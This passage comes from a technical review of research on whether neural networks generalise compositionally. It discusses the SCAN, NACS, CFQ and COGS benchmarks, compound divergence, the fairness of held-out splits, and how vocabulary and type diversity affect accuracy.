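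Results like these later led Baroni to the broader conclusion that networks generalise by similarity, which is enough for new commands that resemble old ones. To support his view that productivity does not require systematic rules, he cited an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas in which one network described objects to another in a code the two had developed. Some of the codes were barely compositional, yet they worked as well for new objects as more compositional ones.

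### Solving SCAN without looking back

Bastings and colleagues argued that SCAN's answers are too easy to produce. Most of a command translates phrase by phrase. For "walk left twice and jump", a network can attend to "walk left twice", write LTURN WALK two times, move on to "jump" and write JUMP. It has to track its place in the command and count repetitions, but it never has to check which actions it has already written. The word "after" only requires it to start with the second half of the command, and this happens at most once per command.

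To test the idea, they removed the connections that feed the decoder's last action back into it. An ordinary decoder with attention receives that action at each step, along with its own previous state and information from the encoder. The modified decoder can still count through its internal state, but it receives no information about its output.

They also reversed the task in NACS (SCAN spelled backwards), where the network reads actions and writes a command that would produce them. Any such command counts as correct. For WALK JUMP, the network may write "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", so "walk" must be followed by "and", and "jump" by "after". A decoder that does not receive its previous word as input can easily mix the two and write "walk after jump", which would produce JUMP WALK.

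The table gives the accuracy of networks with attention, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Random split, SCAN | Random split, NACS | "Turn left" split, SCAN | "Turn left" split, NACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, complete | 100.0% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| GRU, severed | 100.0% | 51.2% | 90.8% | 16.9% |
| Simple recurrent, complete | 100.0% | 99.8% | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| Simple recurrent, severed | 100.0% | 61.1% | 92.0% | 18.6% |

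A perfect score on SCAN's random split thus does not distinguish a complete network from one that fails on almost half of the reversed task. On the "turn left" split, severed versions generally did better than complete ones. Bastings and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a stronger memory for earlier outputs lets a network pick up accidental regularities in the training answers. However, severing an LSTM lowered its "turn left" score from 83.8% to 57.6%.

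Bastings and colleagues concluded that simple models can do well on SCAN without compositional generalisation, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim, that SCAN, unlike other sequence tasks, does not require a decoder to use its earlier output. SCAN's rules are local, so a decoder that finds the phrase before "twice" and carries it out two times is applying the rule for "twice", whether or not it can see its earlier output. The networks that could not see their earlier output also gained nothing on the jump split, where the GRU scored 0.7% and the simple network 2.7%.

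It is also uncertain how much that demand matters in practice. NACS was meant to resemble translation more closely, but in the researchers' own English-to-French translation experiment the severed GRU scored 30.2 BLEU instead of 32.1, a much smaller loss than its drop of almost 50 points on NACS.

### Fewer examples than Lake and Baroni needed

Other results from the same study favour the networks. Lake and Baroni trained every network for a fixed number of steps, whereas Bastings and colleagues held back a tenth of the training commands and stopped training when accuracy on them was best. They also tested each type of recurrent network with and without attention, and found that attention helped. Lake and Baroni's overall-best network did not have it.

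A GRU with attention and the new stopping rule needed far fewer examples of "jump" in longer commands to learn how the word behaves. The table compares its accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands with that of Lake and Baroni's overall-best network.

| "Jump" commands added to training | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni's LSTM | 0.1% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 70.2% | 89.9% |
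| GRU with attention, SCAN | 58.2% | 80.3% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| GRU with attention, NACS | 5.5% | 11.0% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 42.0% |

Lake and Baroni had expected a rule-following learner to need at most one example. The GRU came closer to that than their own network did, though it still got about two fifths of the commands wrong after one example. The slow rise in Lake and Baroni's curve was therefore partly due to their network and training procedure. The rise was still slow in the reversed task, even for a complete GRU.

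The invented word "daxy" also caused less trouble than it had for Lake and Baroni. The GRU of Bastings and colleagues translated 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences correctly into French and 54.2% correctly in the other direction. It did no better with the familiar word "tired" in the same sentence frames, scoring 62.5% and 33.3%, so the new word was at no disadvantage in this system. Each percentage is based on only 24 translations, from eight sentences and three runs.

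### Different designs pass different splits

Unlike a recurrent network, a convolutional network computes each position's state from a fixed window of neighbouring words, and its upper layers cover longer stretches. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, took a convolutional network built for translation and trained it on SCAN without changing its design. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, later trained a transformer and several modified versions of it on SCAN.

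The table shows the best average accuracy for each design. As in Lake and Baroni's study, the researchers chose the settings by their test scores, so the figures are slightly inflated. The "around right" column gives results for the split that removes "around right" for every action verb.

| Design | Random | Jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Convolutional network | 100.0% | 69.2% | 56.7% |
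| Transformer | 100.0% | 3.4% | 97.6% |
| Modified transformer | 100.0% | 43.0% | 92.6% |

The transformer's two scores fit the distinction Loula and colleagues drew. It combined well-practised words almost perfectly but did not learn from a single command how to use a new word. The "around right" test alone would have suggested that it had learned SCAN's rules, and the "jump" test alone that it had learned none.

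The convolutional network got more than half of the commands right on both splits. Dessì and Baroni found that its error rate was about the same whichever word a command contained. They had first suspected that it had learned some rules, such as the one for "twice", and missed others, such as the one for "thrice", but then its errors would have clustered on commands containing particular words.

The network often got one command right and another wrong when the two differed only in the verb, as Baroni had reported for the jump split. In the "around right" split, it carried out "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". All the action verbs behave identically in SCAN, so no rule of the language distinguishes these commands. Dessì and Baroni concluded that the network had generalised considerably without anything like rule-based reasoning, and that the boundary between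 pattern matching and symbolic composition might be less sharp than researchers had assumed.

They could not explain why convolution helped. Wider windows, which should favour learning whole templates, improved scores on the random split, but on "around right", which requires the longest new patterns, the best decoder had a window of a single position. Attention more clearly helped, since restricting it to some of the six layers usually lowered scores on the harder splits, though it hardly changed them on the random split. The network also scored near zero on the length split, because it had learned a separate embedding for each position and had none for positions beyond the training lengths.

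### Looking for rules inside the network

High scores and odd errors are both evidence from behaviour. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, rank evidence that a network has learned rules in three levels. The weakest is accuracy on a standard test. Stronger evidence comes from changing one feature of the problem at a time and observing the network's behaviour. The strongest is an explicit grammar recovered from the network's internal computations and shown to account for its answers. Willkomm and colleagues applied the first two levels to Lake and Baroni's later meta-learning method and found that a high test score was not enough to show that a network had learned rules.

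Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, had already tried something close to the third level, and their result favoured the networks. They trained a GRU without attention that got 98.47% of SCAN's random test commands right, and asked whether its embedding of a command was implicitly a symbolic structure.

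Such a structure pairs each word with a role, such as "verb of the first half". The word and the role each have a list of numbers, **f** and **r**. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a table, written **f** ⊗ **r**, that represents the word in that role. The embedding of the command is then the sum of these tables over all its words, passed through one fixed linear transformation:

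embedding ≈ W(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

Here W and **b** are the same for every command. A second network, rather than the researchers, determined the roles. It was trained to match the GRU's embeddings as closely as possible, and it learned up to 50 roles and which one to give each word.

The researchers then gave the GRU's decoder the approximation in place of the real embedding, and it still produced the correct actions for 94.83% of commands. The figure was 4.52% with an approximation that ignored word order and 44.00% with the best set of hand-designed roles. When the researchers altered an embedding according to the formula, the decoder's output changed as predicted.

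If the GRU had stored SCAN's 102 simple commands as unanalysed wholes, a formula that adds up separate words would fit poorly, so the good fit counts against that idea. The formula can still absorb some exceptions, because a word's role depends on the words around it. Soulos and colleagues also examined only a network trained on the random split. Their result shows that an ordinary recurrent network can develop structured representations, but not that the structure would extend to a word like "jump" that the network had seen only on its own.

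Two studies from 2026 related the internal states of small transformers to their mistakes on SCAN-like tasks. In one, *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represented each command word by the network's average internal state at that word, and measured how much the representations of a command's words overlap. For each word, they added up the absolute cosines between its representation and those of the other words, then divided by the number of words in the command. The command's interference score is the highest of these results. For example, if the cosines are 0.6 for "jump" and "left", 0.3 for "jump" and "twice", and 0.1 for "left" and "twice", then "jump" has the highest total, 0.9, and the score for "jump left twice" is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3.

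Commands with higher scores were more likely to fail in every network whose accuracy was neither very low nor near perfect. Lu and colleagues checked that command length and the frequency of word pairs in training did not explain the relation. Such errors would look arbitrary when compared with SCAN's grammar, because two verbs with the same grammatical role can lie at different distances from "left". However, they do not prove that the network lacks rules, because a network that applied the right rule but sometimes confused the words in the command would make the same errors.

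An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, measured how well a simple learned function could predict a network's internal state for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the states for its parts. When they inserted meaningless words into the training commands, the prediction error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training networks to keep the error low improved that accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. This last result calls for caution because the training penalty defines the state for the whole phrase as the average of the states for its two words, and a simple function can compute an average whether or not the network is systematic.

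### Do gains on SCAN carry over to other tasks?

If SCAN measured a general ability, a change that raised SCAN scores should also help on other tasks. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), Lake, Baroni and three colleagues tested this with commands whose meaning depends on a visual scene. They tried a method that had worked on SCAN, which creates extra training examples by recombining pieces of existing ones. Both this method and a strong standard network failed most of the new task's splits. They concluded that methods that had succeeded on SCAN largely exploited peculiarities of that data set.

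Chaabouni and colleagues used translation as their test. Because the convolutional network had done well on "jump", they copied two of its features into a transformer. One was a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the attention's output each layer uses. The other either limited attention to nearby words or favoured them. The gate alone raised accuracy on the jump split from 3.4% to 17.2%. Adding a learned preference for certain distances between words raised it to 43.0%. This version is the modified transformer in the table above.

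On German-to-English translation, which has plentiful training data, this model scored 34.66 on BLEU and the ordinary transformer 34.64. The other modifications also raised the jump score but translated worse than the ordinary transformer, so a gain on SCAN did not predict a gain in translation. The version that replaced self-attention with convolutions scored 25.7% on "jump" and had the lowest translation score, 33.44.

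The modified transformer did help where training data were scarce. In translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, its BLEU scores were 3.6% to 13.1% higher than the ordinary transformer's, but the translations were still very poor. The largest percentage gain was in translation from English to Nepali, where the score rose from 4.43 to 5.01.

The most direct comparison with the jump split used French adjectives, some of which come before the noun ("nouvelle réponse", new response) and others after it ("réponse spécifique", specific response). Chaabouni and colleagues filtered European Parliament proceedings so that each of eight nouns appeared with only one adjective, always in the same order. The 659 test sentences paired these nouns with adjectives that require the opposite order. The modified transformer produced both the right noun and the right adjective 14% more often, again in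 relative terms.

The ordinary transformer's mistakes resembled InferSent's tying of words to their training contexts. In training, "solution" had appeared only with "permanent", which follows the noun in French. Given "good solution" to translate, the transformer produced "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution". It kept the noun first, as if the noun determined the order, which in French depends on the adjective.

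It is harder to tell whether the improvement came from better rules. A preference for nearby words could help any network that learns from little data, since related words in a sentence tend to be close together. The researchers also chose the modified transformer for these later tests because it had not lost accuracy on German, so its success is little evidence of how a model chosen only for its SCAN score would do. The version that could attend only within a fixed distance had reached 33.6% on "jump", but it did worse than the ordinary transformer on every Nepali and Sinhala test.

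Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, widened the comparison to six kinds of model and 18 splits of four data sets, and measured how similarly each pair of splits ranked the models. Their measure is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.22 between different splits, compared with 0.76 when they retrained the same models on the same split from new starting points. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed their threshold of 0.7 for high agreement, and SCAN agreed least with the other data sets. With only six models, the figure for any single pair is rough, but the average is far too low to be explained by variation between training runs.

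T5 and BART, two models that had learned from large amounts of text before training on these tasks, scored similarly on COGS but very differently on SCAN's jump split. On COGS, which requires models to turn English sentences into logical formulas, T5 scored 82.9% on the test of new combinations and BART 78.6%. On the jump split, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%.

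## How did later tests decide what counts as new, and when is such a test fair?

Lake and Baroni chose by hand what to withhold from training, which was one verb in the jump split and long answers in the length split. Different choices led to different conclusions about the same network design, since a transformer failed on "jump" and passed on "around right". From 2019, several groups looked for a more principled way to choose. Some measured how new the test examples were, and others used distinctions from linguistics. Their tests found more failures, and researchers disagreed about which of them a network could have avoided.

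### Measuring how new the combinations are

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a data set called Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). A program generated 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The network has to turn each question into a formal query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a large database of facts. The program used 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules produced each question.

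Keysers and colleagues call single rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. They wanted atoms to be equally common in training and test, and compounds to differ as much as possible. For example, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets contain the same verbs, names and question patterns, but the verbs are swapped.

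Compound divergence measures the difference on a scale from 0 to 1:

compound divergence = 1 − Σ *p*ᵏ^0.1 × *q*ᵏ^0.9

Here *p*ᵏ is the share of compound *k* among the compounds in the training set, *q*ᵏ is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. The sum is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two sets have no compound in common. Atom divergence uses the same formula with both exponents set to 0.5.

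Because the exponent on the training side is small, compound divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does. For example, suppose the test set consists of "who produced" and "did X direct" questions in equal numbers. The training set consists mostly of "who directed" and "did X produce" questions, but a share *s* of it is divided equally between the two test compounds. Verbs and question patterns are then equally common in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. Each test compound adds (*s*/2)^0.1 × (1/2)^0.9 = *s*^0.1/2 to the sum, so compound divergence is 1 − *s*^0.1.

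| Share of training questions that use the test compounds | Compound divergence | The same with exponents of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The real calculation also includes larger compounds, and gives little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a particular larger one.

To build a split, a program adds questions one at a time to the training or test set while keeping both divergences close to chosen targets. In the hardest CFQ splits, compound divergence is about 0.7 and atom divergence is at most 0.02. The networks trained on about 96,000 questions. Keysers and colleagues chose the networks' settings using only a random split, so the scores on the hard splits did not benefit from tuning to the test, unlike Lake and Baroni's best scores.

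| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, hardest | SCAN, random | SCAN, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer (a variant) | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues also built splits between these extremes, and accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. On SCAN, the networks stayed close to 100% until divergence reached about 0.2. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a later study of the same data, the link between divergence and accuracy also holds for networks designed specifically for compositional generalisation.

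The jump split does not meet the first of Keysers and colleagues' two conditions. "Jump" occurs in every test command but in only about a tenth of the training examples, so the split changes both how common the verb is and what it combines with. The change in frequency cannot be the only reason networks fail on SCAN, because they also failed on the hardest splits in the table, where every rule was about equally common in training and test.

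However, higher divergence does not always make a test harder. If a training set contains more compounds that the test never uses, the share *s* shrinks and divergence rises, but the extra variety may help the network find the rule. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reports SCAN variants in which accuracy rose with compound divergence for this reason. The link in CFQ therefore holds when the test moves away from a given body of data, but not in general.

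### Five tests in place of one

Compound divergence combines every way a test example can be new into one number. Hupkes and colleagues instead divided compositionality into five properties, each with its own test. Their artificial language consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "append swap F G H , repeat I J" means to swap the first and last letters of F G H and then add I J twice, which gives H G F I J I J.

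The table shows the average scores of three networks, which got 79%, 85% and 92% on an ordinary test. The substitutivity and localism scores are how often a network's answers agree under two conditions. The other scores are accuracy, and on the overgeneralisation test the answer that follows the rule counts as correct.

| Test | What the network has to do | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
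| Systematicity | Combine two functions that never stood next to each other in training | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Handle longer sequences than in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Give the same answer when a synonym replaces a word | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, rare contexts | The same, with a synonym that occurred only in very short commands | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | Give the same answer when it has to work out the parts separately first | 46% | 59% | 54% |
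| Overgeneralisation | Apply the general rule to training examples that are exceptions to it | 68% | 79% | 88% |

Hupkes and colleagues treat overgeneralisation as evidence that a learner is using a rule, even though it may look like a fault. For example, children who say "goed" instead of "went" have not heard the word from adults, so they have probably applied a rule for the past tense.

In these terms, SCAN's length split tests productivity. The jump split tests systematicity, but it also resembles the harder version of substitutivity, because the network has to treat a word it has seen in few contexts like words it has seen in many. Hupkes and colleagues require a held-out combination to be "plausible given the rest of the corpus", and the dispute is about whether "jump twice" is plausible to a learner that has seen only the SCAN training commands.

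### New words and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, objected that compound divergence can split the data with no principled linguistic difference between training and test. They went back to choosing the gaps themselves, but based them on the kinds of generalisation that English speakers make. In COGS, a network reads a sentence and writes a logical formula for its meaning. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where x₁ is a cat and x₂ is a smiling event whose agent is x₁. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

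The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 gaps. Eighteen of the gaps require lexical generalisation, in which a word appears in a structure that occurs with other words in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog").

The other three require structural generalisation, in which the structure itself is new. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two involve deeper nesting than in training, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

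Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences. Across the 21 gaps, the transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32% and a two-directional LSTM 16%. Scores on the structural gaps were at or near zero, so the transformer averaged about 41% on the lexical gaps.

Most of the lexical failure depended on how the researchers trained the network. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists a later transformer that averaged 95% on the lexical gaps after longer training and with a different way of representing word positions. It still scored 0% on all three structural gaps. T5, which had already learned from a large amount of text, scored 97% on the lexical gaps, 0% on both modified subjects and nested clauses, and 9% on nested phrases such as "in the bottle on the table".

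COGS also has a close counterpart to "jump" in the name "Paula", which appears in training only once, as a word on its own. Wu and colleagues' transformer got 97.6% of the test sentences right when such a name was the subject and 62.4% when it was the object.

### Does the notation cause the failures?

Wu and colleagues argued that the scores of zero on COGS come largely from the way it writes meanings as formulas. A formula needs labels for the things and events it describes, such as a cat or an act of smiling, but any consistent labels would do. COGS counts an answer as correct only if every label matches the position of its word in the sentence.

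They first deleted symbols that carried no information. In the original format, each label consists of "x", an underscore and a number, written as three separate symbols. Removing the first two raised the transformer's score on names like "Paula" as objects from 62.4% to 81.1%, probably because "x" followed a comma 44,846 times in the training data, while the most common name, "Emma", followed one 4,279 times. A decoder that had learned this pattern tended to write "x" where a name belonged.

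The nested sentences are longer than any in training, so they need position numbers that the network has never produced. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, without adding deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples, their networks far surpassed the best published scores on nesting. The numbering was probably not the main obstacle, since Kim and Linzen had found that only 0.5% of the errors on nested sentences had the right structure but the wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors the network had stopped too early, as networks often did on SCAN's length split.

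For the modified subjects, Wu and colleagues changed a small share of the training sentences so that modifiers appeared with low position numbers too. They moved some objects to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") and inserted "um" in places. The transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5%. A separate experiment instead added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", and the score rose to 24.7%, or to 82.7% when these phrases had the same notation as "on the plate".

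The last figure is weak evidence for the notation argument. Moisio and colleagues point out that "painting" then behaves like one more preposition, so the network has already seen the structure in subjects and only has to handle a new word in it. They also found that the smaller gain almost vanished when the new phrases occurred only in subjects, although this changes the numbering in subjects just as much. The remaining figure, 20.5%, shows that the notation matters but does not explain most of the failure.

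Wu and colleagues then released a revised test, ReCOGS, with random labels and a scoring method that accepts any consistent relabelling. Networks scored above zero on every gap, but the transformer got only 4.5% of the modified subjects right and the LSTM 13.4%. ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall, partly because the position numbers in COGS had also helped the networks.

The notation argument hardly applies to the jump split, because SCAN's answers contain no labels and each action is a single symbol. JUMP never appears next to another action in training, much as a modifier never comes first in a COGS formula. Renaming JUMP would not remove this difficulty, since the new name would be just as unfamiliar next to other actions.

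### A learner with a lookup table

Another objection is that the training data may not determine the right answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a formal way to check this. They imagine a learner that already knows how the parts of each example group together and, at each point where parts combine, stores the inputs it has seen and the result. A training set is fair if this learner gets every test example right. This is guaranteed if each function has occurred in training with every input it can receive.

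Their illustration uses logical sentences of the form "A implies not B" or "A implies indeed B", where A and B are each true or false and "indeed" changes nothing (they write it as a symbol). There are eight such sentences, and four are enough for training:

| Training sentence | What "implies" receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true implies indeed false | true, false | false |
| true implies not false | true, true | true |
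| false implies not true | false, false | true |
| false implies indeed true | false, true | true |

The learner has seen "not" and "indeed" each applied to both truth values, and "implies" applied to all four pairs. It can therefore work out "true implies not true", which it has never seen, by looking up "not true", which is false, and then "true implies false". This works because "implies" operates on truth values, whichever words produced them.

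Geiger and colleagues built a much larger fair task from sentences with "every", "some", "no" and "not every", and also trained the networks on the correct answers for the phrases inside each sentence. Four standard designs scored between 47% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels. Two networks that combined premise and hypothesis step by step, following the right grouping, scored 80% and 90%. Geiger and colleagues blamed the standard designs, three of which compress each sentence into a separate embedding, as InferSent does. A low score is stronger evidence against a network here than on SCAN, because the data are known to be enough for at least one simple learner. But that learner has a large advantage, because it is given the grouping of the parts.

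### Is the jump split fair?

The jump split is unfair under a literal reading of Geiger and colleagues' definition. The training commands never combine "jump" with "twice" or "around left", so the lookup learner has nothing stored for those cases.

But the same definition also rules out SCAN's random split. A lookup learner can return only answers it has stored. In SCAN, most answers belong to exactly two commands, such as "walk and jump" and "jump after walk". By a rough count from the grammar, just under a fifth of the random test commands therefore have an answer that no training command shares. Recurrent networks still got 99.8% of that test right. A condition under which this test counts as impossible is too strict for tasks whose answers are open-ended sequences. It suits inference tasks better, because they have only a few possible labels.

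Moisio and colleagues read the condition more loosely, allowing a function to receive a new input in the test if that input has the same logical form as the inputs in training. Testing "hedgehog" as an object is then fair, because all simple noun phrases have the same form, but testing "the cake on the table" as a subject is not. The jump split is also fair, because "jump" stands for a single action, as "walk" does.

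Baroni's concession concerns how "jump" is distributed in the training data, which neither reading covers. He granted that a learner could reasonably keep "jump" out of longer commands, citing research on how people learn verb patterns in a miniature language. Some English verbs also don't follow a general pattern, and children have to learn these limits partly from what they never hear. As Kim and Linzen note, people say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "gave" allows both orders.

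Lake and Baroni's training set contained about 1,470 copies of "jump", none with a modifier. A learner that draws conclusions from absence would take this as considerable evidence that "jump" stands alone, so the training set gave it more reason than necessary to be cautious about adding modifiers. The single occurrence of "Paula" in COGS is almost no evidence of that kind, which may partly explain why transformers did better with it. But COGS also has hundreds of nouns, while SCAN has only four action verbs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

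Baroni regarded the "around right" split as the control for this objection, since it contains no word that appeared in only a narrow range of contexts during training. The recurrent network still failed there, so the narrow training on "jump" cannot be its only problem. The transformer succeeded on the same split, which fits the objection much better.

### Are new structures too much to ask?

Wu and colleagues conceded that the test of modified subjects may be unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense. A learner that sees modifiers only in objects may reasonably infer that they belong only there, since languages often treat subjects and objects differently. Moisio and colleagues report that Jabbar and colleagues (2025) went further, calling the test ill-posed, meaning that the data do not settle the answer, and treating the difference between lexical and structural generalisation as fundamental.

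They gave three pieces of evidence. A lexical test becomes harder when the test word's distribution differs from that of other words in its class. The structural test becomes easier when some of its own examples are added to the training set. Language models trained on ordinary text that included the structure handled it without trouble. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that particular structural tests are harder than particular lexical ones. The reply is fair, and the first result blurs the distinction between the two kinds of test. "Jump" is a lexical case with an unusual distribution, and networks did about as badly on it as on the structural cases in COGS.

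Moisio and colleagues also reject the fairness condition as too strict. Geiger and colleagues present it as sufficient for a fair test but then call it a minimal requirement, which implies that it is also necessary. If it were necessary, nobody could fairly expect a network to understand a new structure, yet people regularly understand new structures. Moisio and colleagues give the example of a sentence with a 32-word subject, which says that Noah was impressed that a hedgehog ate most of a cake and went to sleep in a burrow she had dug the summer before. Few readers have met a subject with that exact structure, but most will understand it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) likewise assumes that people can assign meanings to new grammatical structures after finite experience.

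This is a good argument against treating the condition as necessary, but it doesn't show that COGS provides enough data. Readers of the hedgehog sentence have seen many subjects with other kinds of modifiers, while the COGS training data contains none. The same difference in prior experience weakens Lake and Baroni's comparison with a person who hears "dax" and at once understands "dax twice", because that person already knows hundreds of verbs and has heard "twice" with many of them.

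Kim and Linzen avoid part of the difficulty in how they state the aim of such tests. They accept that a model could fill the gaps in its training data in many systematic ways, and they want to know whether it fills them as people do. On that view, the jump split may have more than one logically possible answer, but it needs evidence that people with the same limited experience would agree on one. Getting that evidence takes an experiment with words and rules that are new to the participants.

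## Does a low score show that networks cannot learn the rules?

A network that fails the jump split may be unable to learn SCAN's rules, or it may have found another solution that fits its training commands equally well. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. Some changed the training commands but still never showed the network "jump" in a longer command. Others kept the commands and changed the network, or changed only how they trained it. Both approaches raised scores, in several cases from almost zero to almost 100%.

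### More verbs in the same amount of data

In the jump split, a network can learn how verbs combine with other words from only three verbs: "walk", "run" and "look". Patel and colleagues added invented verbs that follow the same grammar as "walk", each with its own action, and removed enough old commands to keep the training set no larger than the original 13,200. The test commands did not change, and "jump" appeared in training only once, on its own.

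Networks trained with a single copy of "jump" and the three original verbs still scored close to zero, so Lake and Baroni's repetition of the word was not the main cause.

Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both LSTMs and transformers, and with 100 verbs the networks scored almost perfectly. The result held when Patel and colleagues made the task harder. They held out ten verbs, showing each only on its own, and the best transformer still got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. They also replaced the single-word command "jump" with one longer command, such as "jump twice", so that the network had to work out what "jump" means from its use. Networks trained on the original verbs again scored near zero, while those trained on 100 verbs were nearly perfect. With enough verbs, transformers did well after training on as few as 2,000 commands, less than a fifth of the original number.

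Lake and Baroni had also repaired most of the failure by adding data, but they added commands that contained "jump". Here the network never saw "jump" in any of the test combinations, so it had to learn how to handle "jump twice" from other verbs.

Besides the words it holds out, COGS has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names from which a model can learn how words behave. Patel and colleagues ran the same experiment in reverse by removing some of these from the training data while keeping its size at 2,500 sentences. Accuracy on held-out words fell as the vocabulary shrank, which helps to explain why transformers handle new words better in COGS than in SCAN.

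### What changes inside the network

As the number of verbs grew, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs on all three distance measures that Patel and colleagues used. If "jump" is near "walk", the network is more likely to treat the two words alike. This is a correlation, and Patel and colleagues did not investigate why training moves the embedding. One plausible reason is that a network can learn separately what "twice" does to each of three verbs, but does better with one procedure for all of them when there are 100.

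Another of their experiments suggests that the trouble lies mainly in the output. They changed the meaning of "jump" to the action WALK and left the rest of the original jump split unchanged. A transformer then scored almost perfectly. In training it had still seen the word "jump" only on its own, but it had often produced WALK next to other actions. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation for the success on "turn left".

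The size of the network mattered too. Patel and colleagues enlarged the embeddings and internal states of their transformers, retuning the other settings for each size. Larger networks tended to generalise worse to "jump", although every size scored almost perfectly on SCAN's random split. The larger networks may have memorised the training commands. The effect of size weakened when the training set contained more verbs. Depth may matter less than width. An and Du varied their small transformers from one layer to ten and found hardly any difference in accuracy on a language similar to SCAN.

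### From new words to new structures

Patel and colleagues dealt only with new words. Moisio and colleagues asked whether the same remedy works for new structures, where transformers had done much worse. They define the type diversity of a kind of phrase as the number of different ways the grammar can build it. English builds "a cat" and "the mice" in the same way, from an article and a noun, but builds "a cat on a mat" differently. Adding nouns therefore does not raise the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding adjectives does. Each verb counts as a separate way to build a verb, so Patel and colleagues had raised the type diversity of verbs.

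Moisio and colleagues built variants of SCAN with three held-out items, each of which appeared in training in a single simple command:

| Held-out item | Its one training example | Other items of the same kind added to training |
|---|---|---|
| A verb | "jump" | 0 to 90 invented verbs |
| A way to combine a verb with a direction | "walk opposite right" | 0 to 90 invented patterns |
| A way to order three phrases | a command that puts "walk", "look" and "run" in a new order | 0 to 16 other orders |

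One of the invented patterns is "avaa", and "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. Combining every level of the three kinds gave 120 training sets, almost all of nearly equal length. The researchers trained a transformer on each set from 14 starting points, for a total of 1,680 networks.

Without added diversity, the networks scored about 0% to 3% on each kind of held-out item. With high diversity they scored between 60% and 90%, and structures were no harder than words. With ten extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" was 3% in one set of variants, and only 14% when the researchers also added 90 patterns. With 90 extra verbs it reached 93%, but adding 90 patterns as well lowered it to 76%. The training sets did not grow, so each verb then had fewer examples.

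### Modified subjects in COGS

The hardest test for the type-diversity explanation is the COGS gap in which modifiers such as "on the plate" appear only on objects in training but on subjects in the test. Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data step by step, but never the tested structure. Each row of the table keeps the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy on modified subjects |
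|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented structures | 92.4% |

More data alone does not explain the gains. The network in the first row had 60% more training sentences than the original set, all of the old kinds, and scored no better than without them. The tenses are a useful check because they add no new ways of building a noun phrase. As the hypothesis predicts, adding them changed the score by only four points, while scores varied by more than ten points between initialisations.

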